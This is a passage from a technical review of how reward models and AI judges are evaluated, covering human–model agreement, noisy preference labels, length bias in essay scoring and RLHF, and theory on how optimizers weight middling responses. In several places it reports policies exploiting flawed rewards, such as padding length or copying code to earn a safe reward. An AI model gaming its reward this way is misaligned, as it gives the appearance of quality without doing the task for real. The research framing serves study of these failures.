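| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STS-B | Similarity of two sentences | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| MoralChoice | Moral choices | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| ToxiGen | Toxicity | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| SummEval | Summaries | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| MT-Bench | Answers to open-ended questions | 0.52 | 0.58 |

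The models' low agreement with the panel on MT-Bench looks much less bad given that an additional person would probably have reached only 0.58, largely because the responses varied so little in quality. The average difference between the models' scores and the panel's was smaller on MT-Bench (0.43 points on the five-point scale) than on the sentence-similarity task (0.51 points), where agreement was far higher.

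The models still seem to do worse than people on open-ended tasks. Averaging six models removes much of their random error, yet the average fell short of the estimate for one person on both MT-Bench and SummEval. The models also agreed with each other less than the people did. On MT-Bench, the estimated reliability of a single rater is 0.43 for people and 0.22 for models. People and models scored the same items, so a narrower range of quality cannot explain this difference. All of these gaps are imprecise because each benchmark had only 25 items.

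The choice of scale made a smaller difference. Over all 150 items, agreement between the models and people was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10. But no scale was best everywhere, since agreement on MT-Bench was highest on the 0–10 scale, at 0.57. Li and colleagues recommend paying attention to the scale.

The scale matters more if a model's scores define the quality bands. Li and colleagues rescaled each model's scores to a common range and compared them across the three scales. On sentence similarity, toxicity and moral choices, the scores were nearly the same whichever scale the model used, with average intraclass correlations of about 0.95. On MT-Bench the average was 0.74. The same model could therefore rate the same response as middling on one scale and good on another. An evaluation that sorts responses by a model's score and then finds lower agreement in the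 middle may partly be measuring this instability. Human scores also depend on the scale, but averaging several people's scores makes them steadier.

### What the preference labels record

The comparisons so far use the average human judgment as the truth, but one person's judgment can be a poor estimate of that average. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic researchers agreed with crowdworkers on only about 63% of roughly 320 pairs from the company's test set. The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. These pairs may have been unusually hard, since the reward model was several percentage points less accurate on them than on the full test set.

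Two people who disagree may want different things from a response. More troublingly, they may have no real preference and choose only because the task requires it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this happens often and that developers should check for it before training a reward model. They cite survey research from the 1960s onward, which found that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. They also cite experiments in which people chose one option in a direct comparison but rated the other higher.

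Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish several things a label can record. An annotator may have a stable preference, may form one on the spot from whatever stands out, or may have none. Annotators can also be consistent but answer different questions, for example if one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Checking whether people give the same answer twice would reveal missing preferences, but not these differences in interpretation.

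In two datasets, Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistent answers leaned in a particular direction. In 18.6% of cases, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful. Removing them also shifted average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Some of those majorities may have been so narrow that removing almost any annotator would have reversed them. The ratings also concerned harm, on which people's values differ. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that preferences are probably stable when one response is clearly better than another.

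That concession suggests that labels are least trustworthy on pairs with no clear difference in quality, whether both responses are poor, middling or excellent. Labels on middling pairs are especially unreliable if the responses have different strengths and weaknesses, because annotators then have to decide on the spot which matter more. An annotator may reject one answer for a factual slip, then prefer it a month later after noticing that the other is awkwardly structured.

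Random choices of this kind do limited harm to a reward model trained on many pairs. If annotators split evenly between two kinds of response, the Bradley–Terry formula gives both kinds the same score, which is the right result when people have no preference. The reward model's accuracy on those pairs will be about 50%, but no reward model could do better. Choices that lean the same way do more harm. If annotators without a real preference tend to pick the response that looks more polished, the reward model will learn to reward polish. It will then agree with the labels more often than a model that ignored polish, so the mistake would look like an improvement in a test that used labels from the same annotators.

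## Length as a stand-in for quality in essays and in model responses

Raters tend to give longer essays higher scores. Attali and Burstein, who helped develop ETS's e-rater engine, concede that a machine that only counted words could match human raters almost as well as the raters match each other, though they say it would clearly not be a valid scorer. Length may be a better guide to quality at the low end of the scale than at the high end. A very short answer is often poor because it leaves things out, but an excellent answer need not be longer than an adequate one.

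Suppose poor responses average 100 words, adequate ones 250 and excellent ones 270, with a standard deviation of 50 words in each group (invented numbers). A scorer that always prefers the longer response would rank adequate above poor 98% of the time and excellent above poor 99% of the time, but excellent above adequate only 61% of the time. With equal numbers of each kind of pair, its overall accuracy would be 86%, but it would be only about 80% on pairs that include an adequate response and on pairs that include an excellent one. Relying on length would therefore reduce accuracy on excellent responses about as much as on adequate ones.

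### Agreement with length held fixed

A partial correlation estimates how closely two sets of scores agree among responses of the same length. If H is the human score, M the machine score and L the length, it is

(rHM − rHL × rML) / √((1 − rHL²) × (1 − rML²)),

where each r is the ordinary correlation between two of them. Suppose the human and machine scores each correlate at 0.7 with length and at 0.8 with each other. Then the partial correlation is (0.8 − 0.49) / 0.51, or about 0.61. The 0.49 is the correlation the two scores would have if length were all they had in common. A machine that only counted words would correlate at 0.7 with the human scores, which doesn't look much worse than 0.8.

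The drop from 0.80 to 0.61 does not prove that the machine relies on length more than people do. If a second person's scores also correlated at 0.7 with length and at 0.8 with the first person's scores, the partial correlation between the two people's scores, controlling for length, would also be 0.61. Human scores do correlate with each other partly because of length. In *Analytic Scoring of TOEFL CBT Essays*, raters scored six separate qualities of each essay, and those scores correlated highly with each other and with the overall scores. The study attributes these correlations largely to essay length.

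### Word counts in essay scoring

Page's early essay grader depended on length, though far from entirely. *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* calls a feature that a computer can count a "prox", and the quality it approximates a "trin". Among 30 proxes, word count correlated at only 0.32 with teachers' judgments, compared with 0.51 for average word length, but word count had the largest weight in the combined formula. With the other 29 features equal, an essay one standard deviation longer received a prediction 0.32 standard deviations higher. Length alone would have explained 10% of the variance in the teachers' judgments, while all 30 features together explained half.

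The link between length and score is usually stronger in later tests. In *Does Quantity Equal Quality?*, Kobrin, Deng and Shaw found a correlation of 0.62 between word count and score on 2,820 SAT essays, so length explained 39% of the variance in scores.

Chodorow and Burstein (2004), in *Beyond Essay Length*, tested whether the automated scorer e-rater predicted human scores on TOEFL essays better than length alone. An early version, e-rater99, explained little of the variance in human scores beyond what length could predict. A later version, e-rater01, did significantly better because it relied more on topical content and on the complexity and diversity of vocabulary. Human readers and e-rater01 also showed the same differences in scores among Spanish, Arabic and Japanese speakers even with length controlled, so length doesn't fully explain those differences.

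Word count is a high baseline for e-rater to beat. Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?*, cite Chodorow and Burstein's finding that the number of words and its square together explained 53% of the variance in human scores, a multiple correlation of 0.73. Including the square allows each additional word to count for more or less as an essay gets longer.

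For version 2 of e-rater, Attali and Burstein tried to make the features less dependent on length, for example by dividing the number of errors by the number of words. But the two features with the most weight were organization, which compares the parts of an essay with a five-paragraph model, and development, which is the average length of those parts. The number of parts times their average length is roughly the length of the essay. Perelman points out in *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments* that two ETS researchers later found they could replace both features with a word count.

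The organization feature also gave no credit for main points beyond the third. It could help separate an incomplete essay from a complete one, but not a complete essay from an excellent one with the same number of points. Length might have the same weakness as a measure of quality.

### Perelman's critique and the replies to it

In the Los Angeles Times' *New SAT* (2005), Perelman claimed that he could guess an SAT essay's score from its length, even from across a room. Kobrin and colleagues quote another statement of his, that grading by length alone would be right more than 90% of the time. They reply that he had looked at a limited number of samples used to train raters, and that the correlation between length and score in their much larger set was lower than such claims suggested.

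Perelman later argued that timed tests create most of the link between length and score. Using several College Board studies and his own data, he estimated that length explains 40% to 60% of the variance in scores when students have 25 minutes (a correlation of about 0.63 to 0.77), about 20% when they have an hour (0.45), and 10% or less when they have 72 hours (0.32 or less). He also cited a study of untimed psychology essays with a 1,250-word limit, in which length explained only 1.7% of the variance.

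Time may not be the only reason for the fall. Perelman notes that assignments outside timed tests usually specify a length, and nearly all students stay within it. This narrower range of lengths would weaken the correlation between length and score even if raters valued additional words just as much. The comparison also combines different tests and students, so it can't isolate the effect of time.

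Perelman (2017), in *Automated Essay Scoring and NAPLAN*, calls length the strongest single proxy for most scoring machines. His critique of the Hewlett competition's methods gives no correlations between length and score, but he raises a related objection there. The organizers removed paragraph breaks from all the samples, which left the machines with less information about how an essay developed its ideas.

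Human raters reward length too, sometimes with good reason. Kobrin and colleagues argue that a writer needs a certain length to develop a point of view, which is one of the things SAT raters assess. They also mention a 220-word essay that scored 11 out of 12 and a 329-word essay that scored 12. Short essays can therefore score well, though these examples don't show how often they do.

Some of their other results suggest that raters may have been swayed by how long an essay looked. Essays that reached a second handwritten page averaged 7.4 points, compared with 5.3 for the rest. After the researchers adjusted for word count, the averages were 7.2 and 6.5. But the adjustment assumes that every extra word adds the same amount to the score, so a gap would also remain if the first couple of hundred words mattered more than later ones.

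Fleckenstein and colleagues tried to separate length from ability, using TOEFL essays by secondary-school students in Germany and Switzerland. Measures of English proficiency, cognitive ability and background explained 38% of the variance in essay scores, and adding length raised this to 62%. They see this as possible evidence of bias, but they measured proficiency through grades, reading, listening and students' confidence in their writing. None of these directly measures how well a student can build an argument, so part of the additional 24 percentage points may reflect essay quality.

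Training raters does not seem to remove the effect. Fleckenstein and colleagues cite two studies in which experienced raters' scores correlated slightly more strongly with length than novices' did. They also cite evidence from a US national writing test that e-rater gave length more weight than human raters did. A scorer trained on human judgments can therefore exaggerate a preference that people already have.

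### Length within score bands

Fleckenstein and colleagues also published counts useful for testing whether length separates poor essays from adequate ones better than it separates adequate essays from good ones. They selected 1,308 essays that two trained ETS raters had both scored 2, 3 or 4 on a scale from 0 to 5. They divided the essays into thirds by length: up to 261 words, 262 to 318 words, and 319 or more.

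| Human score | Essays | Short | Medium length | Long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 195 | 75% | 17% | 8% |
| 3 | 763 | 34% | 39% | 27% |
| 4 | 350 | 6% | 31% | 62% |

When essays are divided into thirds by length, an essay scored 3 falls in a longer third than an essay scored 2 in 54% of random pairs, and in a shorter third in 11%. For an essay scored 4 and one scored 3, the figures are 56% and 13%. If a coin toss decides pairs in the same third, choosing the essay in the longer third identifies the higher-scored one 71% of the time in the first comparison and 72% in the second. Length therefore predicts the higher score about as well between 3 and 4 as between 2 and 3, which contradicts the claim for this part of the scale.

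The claim could still hold at the very top, because the researchers excluded essays that scored 5, as well as those that scored 0 or 1. The SAT results are slight evidence that it does. Average scores rose from 5.6 for one-paragraph essays to 7.5 for four paragraphs and 7.7 for five, then fell to 7.2 for six or more. But only 73 essays had six or more paragraphs, and an essay can have many paragraphs without being long.

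Two scoring rules based on the same word counts can have opposite patterns of agreement with human scores when agreement is measured separately in each band. In the next table, one rule gives short essays a 2, medium-length essays a 3 and long essays a 4. The other gives each length group its most common human score, which is 3 for short and medium-length essays and 4 for long ones.

| Length-only rule | Exact agreement on 2s | On 3s | On 4s | On all essays | Quadratic weighted kappa |
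| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A different score for each third | 75% | 39% | 62% | 51% | 0.46 |
| Most common score in each third | 0% | 73% | 62% | 59% | 0.34 |

The first rule does clearly worse in the middle of the range, while the second does best there, as many essay scorers do, even though both use the same information. The second rule has the higher exact agreement, but it barely beats the 58% that would come from giving every essay a 3. A dip or peak in exact agreement therefore can't show whether a scorer is responding to anything besides length.

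In a separate experiment, Fleckenstein and colleagues asked 84 trainee teachers to rate essays of different lengths that trained raters had scored equally. The trainees gave the shorter essays higher scores, especially among weak essays. When the trained raters had given a 2, the trainees gave short essays an average of 2.33 and long ones 1.49. For essays with a 3 or a 4, the gap was 0.19 points.

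One explanation is that the trained raters gave weak essays more credit for length than the trainees did, which would fit the idea that length matters most near the bottom of the scale. Fleckenstein and colleagues think it more likely that the trainees undervalued length, perhaps because they expected longer texts to contain more mistakes. With only five essays for each combination of score and length, a few unusual essays could also have affected the result.

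### Length in reward-model training

A student who writes more in 25 minutes may be more fluent or have more ideas. A language model can easily produce extra text, so the length of its response is weaker evidence of ability, though a longer response may still contain more useful information. Training can also make a policy's responses longer if the reward model favors length.

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much longer responses contributed to higher rewards. They trained reward models on three datasets. WebGPT records people's choices between answers to general questions. Stack consists of technical questions and treats the answer with more user votes as the preferred one. RLCD contains dialogues for which a language model wrote deliberately better and worse responses, so no person judged the pairs. The researchers then trained seven-billion-parameter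 policies against these reward models.

To separate the effect of length, they grouped responses by length in 20-token ranges (a token is a word or part of one). They compared the average reward before and after training within each group, then averaged the differences, giving more weight to groups with more responses. This average is the gain in reward at equal length.

| Dataset | Average tokens before and after | Total reward gain | Gain at equal length | Share at equal length | Same share with a stronger drift penalty |
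| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% | 15% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% | 57% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% | 19% |

On WebGPT, only 2% of the gain was attributed to something other than longer responses, but this figure is shaky because few responses from before and after training had similar lengths. The last column comes from training that kept the policy closer to its starting point, which made the lengths easier to compare. On Stack, the responses were already near the length limit, so the policy had less room to gain reward by writing more. The method also counts any useful content that came with the extra length as an effect of length, so the result doesn't show that 98% of the gain on WebGPT was worthless.

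Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that used only length:

reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|.

The length-only reward is highest at a target length, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. Model judges, used in place of people, compared the trained policies with the starting models on 500 prompts per dataset. They preferred the policies trained on length 56%, 59% and 64% of the time, respectively, and those trained with ordinary reward models 58%, 58% and 63% of the time. With 500 prompts, the differences between the two kinds of policy could easily be due to chance.

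The judges may have favored length, but that can't fully explain the results. As a check, Singhal and colleagues generated eight responses from the starting model and kept the longest. On WebGPT, these averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons, while the policy trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. They suggest that the drift penalty made the policy more descriptive instead of just adding text. Without the penalty, the win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

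Attempts to limit length during policy training had mixed results. Rescaling the rewards by their recent average and spread cut WebGPT responses from 230 tokens to 128, and the judges liked them about as much as those from standard training. On RLCD, the same change reduced the win rate against standard training to 41%. A length penalty kept the policy from improving its reward on two of the three datasets. Even in the successful runs, responses stayed longer than before training.

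The researchers also tried to correct the reward models. One method balanced the training pairs so that longer responses didn't win more often than shorter ones. Another, data augmentation, added constructed pairs to the training data. The table gives each reward model's ranking accuracy against its dataset's labels, followed by the correlation between its scores and response length.

| Training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
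| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Balanced for length | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| With data augmentation | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |

Balancing removed the correlation with length on WebGPT and Stack, but accuracy fell sharply, almost to chance on WebGPT. Data augmentation halved the correlation on WebGPT without reducing accuracy. Much of the standard reward model's dependence on length was therefore unnecessary for matching people's choices.

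These percentages are for reward models from 2023 and are not estimates for those in use in 2026. The study also didn't sort responses by human-rated quality, so it can't show whether length bias is worse for middling responses.

Even a constant length bias would cause more ranking errors when responses are similar in quality. Suppose a reward model's score is true quality plus half a point for every standard deviation of length, and length is unrelated to quality. The bias would reverse the order of two responses only 0.2% of the time if their quality differs by 2 points, but 34% of the time if it differs by 0.3. On random pairs, ranking accuracy would therefore fall most for middling responses, because more of the other responses are close to them in quality.

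An evaluator could check for a difference between bands by adding length to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b(rA − rB) + c(LA − LB)))

Here LA and LB are the lengths, and the evaluator estimates b and c from human choices. A negative c would mean that the reward model gives length more weight than people do. Estimating c separately for pairs of poor, middling and excellent responses, as rated by other people, would show where that bias is strongest. A c of zero would mean that the reward model and people give length similar weight, but both may overvalue it.

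## Which quality levels an optimizer presses on: the theory

Errors on middling responses distort training only to the extent that training depends on those responses' scores. Whether most of the optimization pressure falls on the middle depends on the optimizer and on what "middling" means, even though most of a policy's responses are neither its best nor its worst.

### Middling to people and middling for the policy

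A response that is middling on a human scale, like the thin but correct explanation of the blue sky, may not be middling among the responses that one policy gives to the same prompt. Optimizers compare a policy's responses with each other, so the effect of training on a response depends on where it ranks among them. If a policy usually says that the sky reflects the sea, the thin explanation is one of its best responses, and training will make it more common. Training will make it rarer if the policy usually gives the full explanation, because the thin one is then among its worst.

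The gap between the two meanings can be large. In *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the starting language model won only about 5% of comparisons with a stronger version of itself, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. If the quality of both models' responses follows bell curves with the same spread, a 5% win rate puts the weak model's average 2.3 standard deviations below the strong model's. The best of 16 weak responses would be 1.8 standard deviations above the weak model's average, still half a standard deviation below the strong model's average.

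Errors in the middle quality band can therefore matter a great deal for a weak policy, even if the optimizer puts little weight on the middle of that policy's own range. The quality band where errors matter moves up as the policy improves.

### The weight on the middle half

The simplest optimizer is best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, the score that the optimizer uses in place of the truth. The winner comes from the middle half of the policy's range if all n responses fall below the 75th percentile, but not all of them fall below the 25th. The probability of this is

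0.75ⁿ − 0.25ⁿ,

or 31% for the best of 4 and 1% for the best of 16.

Policy gradient methods change the policy's weights instead. In a simplified setting where raising one response's probability has no side effects on particular other responses, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that each response receives a push of

probability × (proxy reward − average proxy reward).

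The difference in brackets is the response's advantage. The optimizer pushes responses with a positive advantage up and the rest down. If proxy rewards are normally distributed, the middle half of the samples receives about 20% of the total push, counting both directions. The top and bottom quarters receive about 40% each, so a sample in the outer quarters gets, on average, about four times as much push as one in the middle half.

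A small push does not by itself make errors harmless, because an error changes the push. But in the same setting, the initial rate of improvement is the sum over all responses of

probability² × advantage in reference reward × advantage in proxy reward,

where the reference reward is the score taken as the truth. If all responses are equally likely, an error of a given size therefore does damage in proportion to the response's distance from the average reference reward. Overrating an exactly average response costs nothing at first, since it only moves probability to a response that is no better or worse than the rest. If reference rewards follow a bell curve and errors are equally large everywhere, the middle half again accounts for about 20% of the possible damage.

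With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting policy, the optimizer maximizes a penalized objective:

average proxy reward − β × KL divergence from the starting policy.

KL divergence measures how much the new policy's probabilities differ from the old ones, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximizes this objective has a simple form:

new probability ∝ starting probability × e^(r/β),

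where r is the proxy reward. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, describes this as exponential tilting, and points out that the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring responses as β shrinks. The table shows where the probability ends up when the starting policy's proxy rewards are evenly spread from 0 to 1.

| Optimizer | Bottom quarter | Middle half | Top quarter |
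| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Penalized objective, β = 1 | 16.5% | 48.5% | 35% |
| Best of 4 | 0.4% | 31% | 68% |
| Penalized objective, β = 0.1 | 0.05% | 8% | 92% |
| Best of 16 | under 0.01% | 1% | 99% |

The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards, because multiplying every reward by ten is equivalent to dividing β by ten. KL divergence is easier to compare, and it is 0.04 nats (the natural-logarithm unit) for β = 1 and 1.30 nats for β = 0.1. Best-of-n sampling produces a divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.19 nats for the best of 2 and 1.31 for the best of 9. Training with β = 1 therefore changes the policy less than picking the better of two responses, while β = 0.1 changes it about as much as picking the best of nine.

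The shares also depend on how the rewards are distributed. With bell-curve rewards, the middle half would keep 48% at the smaller of the same two divergences and 16% at the larger. Under strong optimization, it still loses most of its share, but less than it does with evenly spread rewards.

### Ranking errors at the top and in the middle

Zhang and colleagues prove a theorem about how ranking errors affect the penalized objective. It assumes that training reaches the exact solution given above. It also assumes that, for each prompt, the reference rewards of the starting policy's responses are evenly spread from 0 to 1, so a response's reference reward equals its percentile. The proxy reward must depend only on the reference reward and have the same even spread. Under these assumptions, the reward model can put responses in the wrong order, but it can't give equally good responses different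 scores or give every response a high score.

Under these assumptions, errors have no effect on how far the policy drifts, only on what it gains. The average reference reward after training is

∫ g(u) e^(u/β) du / ∫ e^(u/β) du,

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. Here g(u) is the reference reward of the responses that the reward model scores as u. A perfect reward model has g(u) = u. The factor e^(u/β) grows with the proxy reward, so a mistake counts for more the higher the score at which it occurs.

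The next table applies the formula to reward models that rank one group of responses in reverse order and all others correctly. The first row gives the average reference reward with no errors, and the other rows give how much each reversal lowers it.

| | β = 1 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average with no errors | 0.582 | 0.769 | 0.900 |
| Loss, top quarter reversed | 0.004 | 0.026 | 0.087 |
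| Loss, middle half reversed | 0.020 | 0.051 | 0.025 |
| Loss, middle quarter reversed | 0.0025 | 0.006 | 0.002 |

For groups of equal width, errors near the top always cause more loss. Moving a reversed group up the scale by a distance d multiplies the loss by e^(d/β). The top quarter is 0.375 above the middle quarter, so the same error causes 1.5 times as much loss in the top quarter at β = 1 and over 40 times as much at β = 0.1.

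But the width of the group also matters. Reversing the middle half reduces the gain from training at least eight times as much as reversing the middle quarter, because it puts more responses in the wrong order and moves them further. As a result, reversing the middle half does more harm than reversing the top quarter until β falls to about 0.17, where the policy has changed about as much as it would from picking the best of five. At β = 1, training raises the average only from 0.5 to 0.582. Reversing the middle half removes a quarter of that gain, while reversing the top quarter removes 4%. At β = 0.1, they remove 6% and 22%.

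The two errors also have different effects as the penalty weakens further. If the reward model reverses the middle half, the policy eventually produces few of the affected responses, and the loss shrinks toward zero. If it reverses the top quarter, the average reference reward peaks at about 0.81 when β is near 0.09, then falls toward 0.75 while the proxy reward keeps rising, a pattern called over-optimization.

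Zhang and colleagues conclude that over-optimization comes mainly from errors in ranking the best responses, and that a reward model needs to rank only those correctly to guide training well. In their calculations, a reward model that ranks just the top 10% correctly and gets the rest wrong comes close to the best achievable win rate once the policy has drifted a moderate distance. If it ranks the top 40% correctly, the result is nearly optimal even with the most damaging errors in the rest.

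The conclusion follows from the formula when optimization is strong, but the "best responses" are the best of the starting policy's own samples. For the weak model described earlier, people could easily rate those responses in the middle band. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a reward model's errors in that band are harmless.

### Middling responses with top scores

The assumption that equally good responses get equal scores rules out biases toward features such as length or polish. Gans allows for them by writing the proxy reward as

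r = αq + (1 − α)s,

where q is true quality, s is a spurious feature and α is the weight on quality. Training then multiplies the probability of each quality level by e^(αq/β) and by the average of e^((1−α)s/β) among responses of that quality. Because the exponential grows so fast, a few responses with a large bonus can dominate this average.

Suppose the spurious feature adds 0.5 to the scores of a tenth of the responses at some quality level. At β = 0.1, that level becomes 15.7 times as probable relative to levels with no bonus. Spreading the same total bonus evenly, at 0.05 per response, would make it only 1.65 times as probable. At β = 1, the concentrated and even bonuses have almost the same effect, with factors of 1.06 and 1.05.

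If the error affects a random tenth of the middle half and the reward model scores every other response correctly, the middle half's share of the probability after training at β = 0.1 rises from 8% to 58%. The average reference reward falls from 0.90 to 0.77, a larger loss than reversing the whole top quarter causes. At β = 1, the loss is only 0.002.

The overrated responses are all middling by human rating, but their proxy rewards all lie in the top quarter of the original scale or above it, so whether this counts as an error in the middle depends on which measure the evaluator uses to sort them. The theorem in *Chasing the Tail* is best understood as a result about responses with high proxy rewards, whatever their real quality. A reward model that is noisy on middling responses can therefore do serious harm under strong optimization if some of its errors are large enough to put those responses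 at the top.

### Likely mediocre responses

The formula for the penalized objective describes the policy that training would reach if it ran to completion. Shang and colleagues examine how the policy changes during training, and find that it can stay stuck on mediocre responses for a long time even when every score is correct.

The analysis covers one prompt with a finite list of possible responses. The policy represents each response by a vector of features and computes its probability from the product of those features and a set of adjustable weights. Training takes very small steps and uses exact gradients instead of estimates from samples. The main analysis has no drift penalty. Real language models meet none of these conditions exactly.

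In this setting, errors on responses with below-average proxy rewards are mostly harmless. The average proxy reward never falls during training, so a response that starts below it stays below it, and training keeps pushing it down. If the average is 0, scoring a poor response at −0.5 instead of −1 makes little difference. However, a below-average score does harm if the response is really the best one, and a below-average response can still gain probability if its features resemble those of high-scoring responses.

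Errors on very unlikely responses are also harmless, because the push on a response is proportional to its probability. But the guarantee is weak, since the maximum starting probability for which it holds shrinks exponentially with training time. Suppose the feature vectors have length 1 and the scores are wrong by up to 1. In one unit of training time, a response's logit, the quantity that determines its probability, can change by at most 2. To keep the policy after that time within 1% (in total variation distance) of the one correct scores would produce, the misrated responses must have a combined starting probability below about one in a million. So the result doesn't justify ignoring errors on excellent responses just because they are rare at the start.

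Mediocre responses that the model is already likely to produce are more of a problem. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 5%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 50%, and many different bad ones have a reward of −1 and share the remaining 45%. The average reward is 0, so the best response receives a push of 0.05 × (1 − 0) = 0.05, while the mediocre one receives 0.50 × (0.8 − 0) = 0.40. The mediocre response gains so much faster that the best response's probability falls at first. When nearly all the probability is on the mediocre response, the average is close to 0.8 and the mediocre response gets almost no further push. But by then the best response is so rare that its push is tiny too, and training stalls.

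Now suppose the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1 as well. The average reward falls to −0.9, and the pushes become 0.05 × 1.9 = 0.095 for the best response and 0.50 × −0.1 = −0.05 for the mediocre one. Probability moves directly to the best response. Underrating a mediocre response can therefore speed up training, which Shang and colleagues call a beneficial error.

The reverse error, overrating a poor response, can also be harmful. If a poor response starts out more likely than the best one and gets a mediocre score, the policy can stall on it even though the reward model still ranks the best response first. This matters for scorers that regress to the mean, because they overrate weak responses. Shrinking every score toward the average by the same factor would only slow training, because it shrinks every advantage equally. For the policy to stall this way, the reward model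 must overrate some likely poor responses relative to the others.

### How far the stalling theorem reaches

By the theorem, optimizing with correct scores can take longer than optimizing with scores that underrate the mediocre response, and the difference can be arbitrarily large if the best response is rare enough at the start. Besides the general setting above, the theorem assumes that the features of different responses are unrelated and that there is one best response, one mediocre response with a positive reward, and a set of equally bad responses with rewards of zero or less.

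The theorem also requires the starting policy to give the mediocre response a probability of at least about 89%. With rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, the best response must start with a probability below about one in a million. The example with 5% and 50% is therefore outside the theorem, although simulations by Shang and colleagues with those starting probabilities show a stall.

The guaranteed delay is modest in relative terms. If p is the best response's starting probability, training with correct scores takes at least some constant times p^(−14/13), while training with scores that underrate the mediocre response takes at most another constant times p^(−1). The ratio of these two bounds grows only as p^(−1/13), so p has to fall by a factor of ten trillion for the ratio to grow tenfold. The real delay may be much longer, but the theorem doesn't establish how often stalls occur in practice or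 how long they last.

The result also depends on how similar the mediocre and best responses are. If their features point in opposing directions, making one more likely makes the other less likely, and the policy may never reach the best response. If their features point in similar directions, progress toward the mediocre response also helps the best one. Shang and colleagues prove that when the two are similar enough, underrating the mediocre response can keep the policy from ever reaching the best one, so the error is harmful instead of beneficial.

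A middling response that contains part of an excellent one, like the thin explanation of the blue sky, probably belongs in the similar group. A response that earns moderate scores by avoiding the task, such as a vague answer that fits any question, may not belong there. If so, reward models should give credit for partial progress but not for safe evasions. However, the theory provides no simple way to measure how similar two responses are for a language model.

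A coding task provides evidence that policies stall on safe, mediocre behavior outside these simplified settings too. In *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to rewrite programs to run faster. The reward was zero if the rewritten program failed any test and its measured speedup otherwise, so no reward model or human judgment was involved. At the start, 74.4% of the rewrites were incorrect, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and 2.1% were correct and faster.

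When trained with two standard policy gradient methods, the model soon learned to copy the original program, which safely earns a reward of 1. More than 98% of its programs passed the tests, but even the best of 1,024 attempts at each new problem was on average no faster than the original. The starting probability of the mediocre outcome was far below the theorem's 89%. Copying may have been easy to learn because it works the same way for every program, while a faster rewrite needs a different idea each time.

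Ramasubramanian and colleagues attribute the problem to the objective. The average reward equals the area under a curve that gives, for each possible reward, the policy's chance of exceeding it. Maximizing the average therefore gives equal value to a one-point increase in that chance at every reward level. Their alternative maximizes the average logarithm of the chance, which weights each level by 1/p, where p is the current chance of exceeding it. A level that 5% of responses exceed gets ten times the weight of one that 50% exceed. Training for the best of 16 is more extreme, with weights of

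16 × (1 − p)¹⁵,

or about 7.4 for the 5% level and 0.0005 for the 50% level.

In the coding task, the logarithmic objective raised the average reward to 2.92 and the best of 1,024 attempts to a 7.7-fold speedup. The top scores were fairly trustworthy because they were based on a test suite and measured running times. If a learned reward model assigned the scores, an objective that puts more weight on rare high scores would also put more weight on mistakes among them, including middling responses that the reward model overrates.

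### Small differences in reward

Training can also be slow because the reward model gives a policy's responses nearly equal scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies reward variance, the variance of the reward model's scores among a policy's responses to a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two random responses.

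They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3),

where the average runs over the training prompts and the variance is that of the starting policy. The bound applies to the reference reward as well as the proxy reward. Unlike the stalling theorem, it covers ordinary language models that generate text one token at a time, but it still assumes very small steps and exact gradients. The constant depends on the drift penalty, the maximum response length and how sensitive the model's outputs are to its weights.

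In the sky example, the invented scores are −2.0 for the wrong answer, 1.5 for the thin one and 2.0 for the full one. A policy that gives the wrong and thin answers equally often has a reward variance of 3.06. A policy that gives the thin and full answers equally often has a variance of 0.06, which is 49 times smaller. All else being equal, the minimum training time is 3.7 times as long for the better policy, even though the reward model ranks all three answers correctly.

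Ranking accuracy doesn't detect this problem because it doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores. A reward model could rank every pair of middling responses correctly and still score them so close together that a policy that mostly produces such responses learns very slowly. The gaps don't matter in best-of-n sampling, where Razin and colleagues show that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

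In policy gradient training, a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy arbitrarily more slowly than one that ranks almost every pair of responses wrongly but scores a single good response much higher than the rest. One reward model can also be better than another for some starting policies and worse for others, even when those policies have the same average reference reward. The proofs of both results assume a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each possible response. They show that such cases exist, but not that inaccurate reward models usually train policies faster.

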